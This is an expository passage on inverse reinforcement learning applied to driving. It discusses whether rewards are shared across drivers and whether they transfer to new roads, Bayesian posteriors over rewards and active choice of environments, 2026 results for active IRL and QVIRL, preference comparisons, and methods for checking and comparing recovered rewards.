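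Treating one person's reward as the same on two roads is a reasonable approximation, though someone late for work may trade comfort for time differently than on a Sunday. It is doubtful that strangers share a reward. On Highway 101, rewards learned separately for each driver predicted positions better than a shared reward did, though part of the gain may reflect each driver's surroundings. Drone footage mostly shows different people on different roads, where the theorem's assumption of a shared reward is least plausible.

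The equations offer a partial check on whether two drivers share a reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations with a rank of at most 39, so two policies from the same reward must satisfy at least 61 conditions. Two drivers with different rewards would usually violate some of these conditions, but with short recordings it would be hard to distinguish a violation from sampling error.

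### Transfer needs less than identification

A car can drive well on a new road without knowing the exact reward if the same policy is best there under every remaining candidate. After the driver has chosen the empty lane, w₁ is between 0 and 0.2. Suppose the next road offers B or a collision-free policy that keeps right 80% of the time. Keeping right earns a higher reward under every positive weight in the range, so the car makes the same choice as the driver without knowing the weight. On the road with light traffic, the best policy depends on which candidate is correct, so the car may choose wrongly.

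Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts also yields an optimal policy in a third environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it.

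Economists infer preferences for the same purpose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars were high and had varied too little for researchers to measure the effect of a tax cut directly. They estimated consumers' preferences from behaviour under the existing tax and simulated other rates. As with a learned driving reward, the forecast depends on the preferences staying the same when conditions change.

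### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL doesn't choose a single reward. It starts with a prior probability p(w) for each set of weights and updates it with the demonstrations D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × Π exp(βQ_w(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ_w(s,a′)).

The product runs over the recorded choices and assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver, where Q_w(s,a) is the value of action a in state s under weights w. The full probability of the recording also includes the probabilities of traffic events, but these are the same for every w and cancel. They still affect the posterior through Q_w, so a faulty traffic simulation distorts the posterior as it distorts a single estimate.

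The posterior can also show which road to try next. Suppose the right-lane weight w₁ is equally likely to be 0.15, 0.05 or −0.5, the collision weight is −1, and β = 40. For simplicity, the driver chooses between two whole policies, B and always keeping right. If x is the share of time in collision when keeping right, the probability of keeping right is 1 / (1 + exp(−40(0.5w₁ − x))).

| Right lane | Keeps right if w₁ = 0.15 | If w₁ = 0.05 | If w₁ = −0.5 | Information from first trip | Information from second trip |
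|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (x = 0.1) | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0.11 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Light traffic (x = 0.05) | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0.36 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Empty (x = 0) | 95% | 73% | 0% | 0.62 bits | 0.07 bits |

The expected information from a trip is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the three separate predictions. It is large when each weight gives a fairly definite prediction and the predictions disagree. The best first trip is in the empty lane. If the driver keeps right there, the weight of −0.5 becomes almost impossible, and the other two have probabilities of 57% and 43%. Those two weights give similar predictions for the empty lane, so a trip in light traffic is now the most informative.

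If two rewards predict the same behaviour in every available scenario, no trip can change their relative probability, so it stays the same in the posterior as in the prior. A narrow posterior may therefore reflect only a narrow prior. Showing the posterior's width is better than reporting one number, but it adds no evidence about which reward is correct.

### Tests from 2026

Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing environments when the reward is linear and the expert follows the maximum entropy model. It first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one whose optimal policy is most sensitive to the aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

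The researchers tested it on random decision problems with 20 states, 5 actions and simulated experts. Each method got 100 demonstrated trajectories from a set of ten training environments, although some methods used only one of the ten. The environments in a set were either all about equally different from each other or a mix of near-duplicates and environments unlike the others. The researchers measured the worst shortfall under the true reward over 1,000 unseen environments.

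| Method | Shortfall × 100, equally different | Shortfall × 100, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycle first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycle through all environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

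Actively choosing environments helps most when some of them are redundant. In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 trajectories to match the performance that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal, because an expert who wanders at random there shows that all the reachable squares have the same value. The paper's guarantee does not cover the version that did best, because that version skips the first phase.

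In the last two rows of the table, where the demonstrations came from a single environment, the learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy. This is a reason for caution in driving research, because researchers usually justify IRL by arguing that rewards transfer and copied policies don't. Rewards had that advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators with adjustable road conditions as a natural use, but they ran no driving test.

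In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation that the Bayesian approach requires. Evaluating the formula for one set of weights requires solving a planning problem to get Q_w, and earlier methods did this thousands of times. Their method, QVIRL, instead learns a probability distribution over the Q-values and computes the reward from them in one step, as R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)].

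One experiment in 100 random 8 × 8 grids compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that closely approximates the exact posterior, and AVRIL, an earlier fast method. Each method learned from five demonstrations of five steps each. An interval that should contain the true reward 90% of the time did so in 90.1% of states for QVIRL, 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the average inferred reward scored 70.8 for QVIRL, 75.4 for ValueWalk and −22.2 for AVRIL.

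This paper does include a driving task, in Highway Env, the small simulator that Stoll and colleagues also used. The expert was a program trained on a hand-written reward for speed, keeping right and avoiding crashes. It observed its own position and velocity and those of the four nearest vehicles. QVIRL matched the expert with fewer demonstrations and varied less between runs than AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn. But all the methods matched the expert once they had three demonstrations of at most 30 seconds each, so the task could show little difference between them. The paper reports the car's total reward and how well it predicted the expert's actions. Neither measure shows whether the posterior recovered the bonus for keeping right. Checking this would have been an ideal test because the true reward was available.

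Bajgar and colleagues also used QVIRL to choose the starting situations for new demonstrations. It did nearly as well as ValueWalk in the grids and clearly better than random choice in a simulated moon landing, but they didn't test this on the highway. In another grid test, they gave QVIRL the wrong β. Slightly underestimating the expert's consistency did less harm than overestimating it, and improved the predictions when there were very few demonstrations.

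### Asking instead of watching

An engineer can also show people two clips of driving and ask which one they prefer. The usual model of their answers is the one used to learn a feature from comparisons, with each clip's total reward in place of the feature. Each answer updates the posterior just as a driving decision does. The clips can show situations that the driver has never met or would never choose to enter. Amin and Singh mention a related technique from economics, in which a person is asked directly whether a reward exceeds some amount.

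Comparisons can even separate rewards that differ only by shaping. Earlier, a reward of 0.4 for speed and a reward of 3.6 for speed gained led to identical driving. However, the first reward gives a clip at a steady 120 km/h a higher score than one at a steady 100 km/h, while the second gives both the same score. This comparison separates the two rewards because the clips start at different speeds, so the shaping terms don't cancel. It also requires people to judge only the clip itself, not where the car would get to afterwards.

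A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so ten choices can at best single out one reward among 1,024. Real answers are less informative, because people are inconsistent and may prefer to watch driving that they wouldn't do themselves. Comparisons are also a poor way to learn how much weight the reward should give rare events. If one merge has a crash risk of one in a thousand and another has a risk of one in ten thousand, clips of the two will usually look the same, since neither will contain a crash.

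### Checking a recovered reward

The most useful check is to plan with the reward on roads not used for fitting and compare the result with what the driver does there. Holding out trips on the same roads isn't enough, because all the rewards in the consistent set predict those trips equally well. The new roads should be ones where plausible rewards predict different driving. Even then, a safety filter or an error shared by the fitting and planning simulations can hide a wrong reward.

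A second check compares several rewards that fit equally well. A good way to find them is to search for the largest and smallest value of each weight that keeps the likelihood close to its maximum. This works better than refitting from different starting weights, because a penalty on large weights can steer every run to the same answer. For the driver who chose the empty lane, the search would return 0 and 0.2 for the right lane instead of one number in between. Planning with both extremes then shows which roads need more data. But all these rewards share the same features, traffic model and model of the driver, so they can all be wrong even when they agree.

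The third check measures the distance between two rewards. Comparing them number by number is not useful, as the 90% example shows.

| Situation and action | Likes pulling out | Likes the left lane | Either one, shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the trucks: pull out | −0.11 | −4.61 | 0.06 |
| Behind the trucks: stay | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.15 |
| Left lane: stay | −0.11 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Left lane: drop back | −2.30 | 2.70 | −0.06 |

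Treated as vectors, the first two columns are 91° apart, which would normally mean that they are unrelated. Shaping can be removed by choosing one number per state so that subtracting the resulting bonuses leaves the shortest possible vector. Both rewards then reduce to the last column, so the angle between them is zero. The angle also ignores differences of scale. The distance Skalse and Abate used, which ranges from 0 to 1, ignores both shaping and scale.

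The result depends on the road, because these bonuses involve its transition probabilities. If only one in five attempts to pull out succeeds, the same calculation puts the two rewards about 73° apart, which fits the difference between pulling out 90% and 65% of the time. Two rewards with a distance of zero in one traffic model can therefore produce different driving in another.

Rewards that are a small distance apart can also produce very different behaviour when two behaviours are nearly tied. In the first truck example, the weights with 0.15 for the right lane and those with 0.20 are only 5° apart, yet one car overtakes and the other stays behind the trucks permanently. An engineer can measure a reward's distance from the true reward only when the true reward is known, as it is for a simulated expert. For a human driver, the engineer can only measure the distance between candidate rewards.
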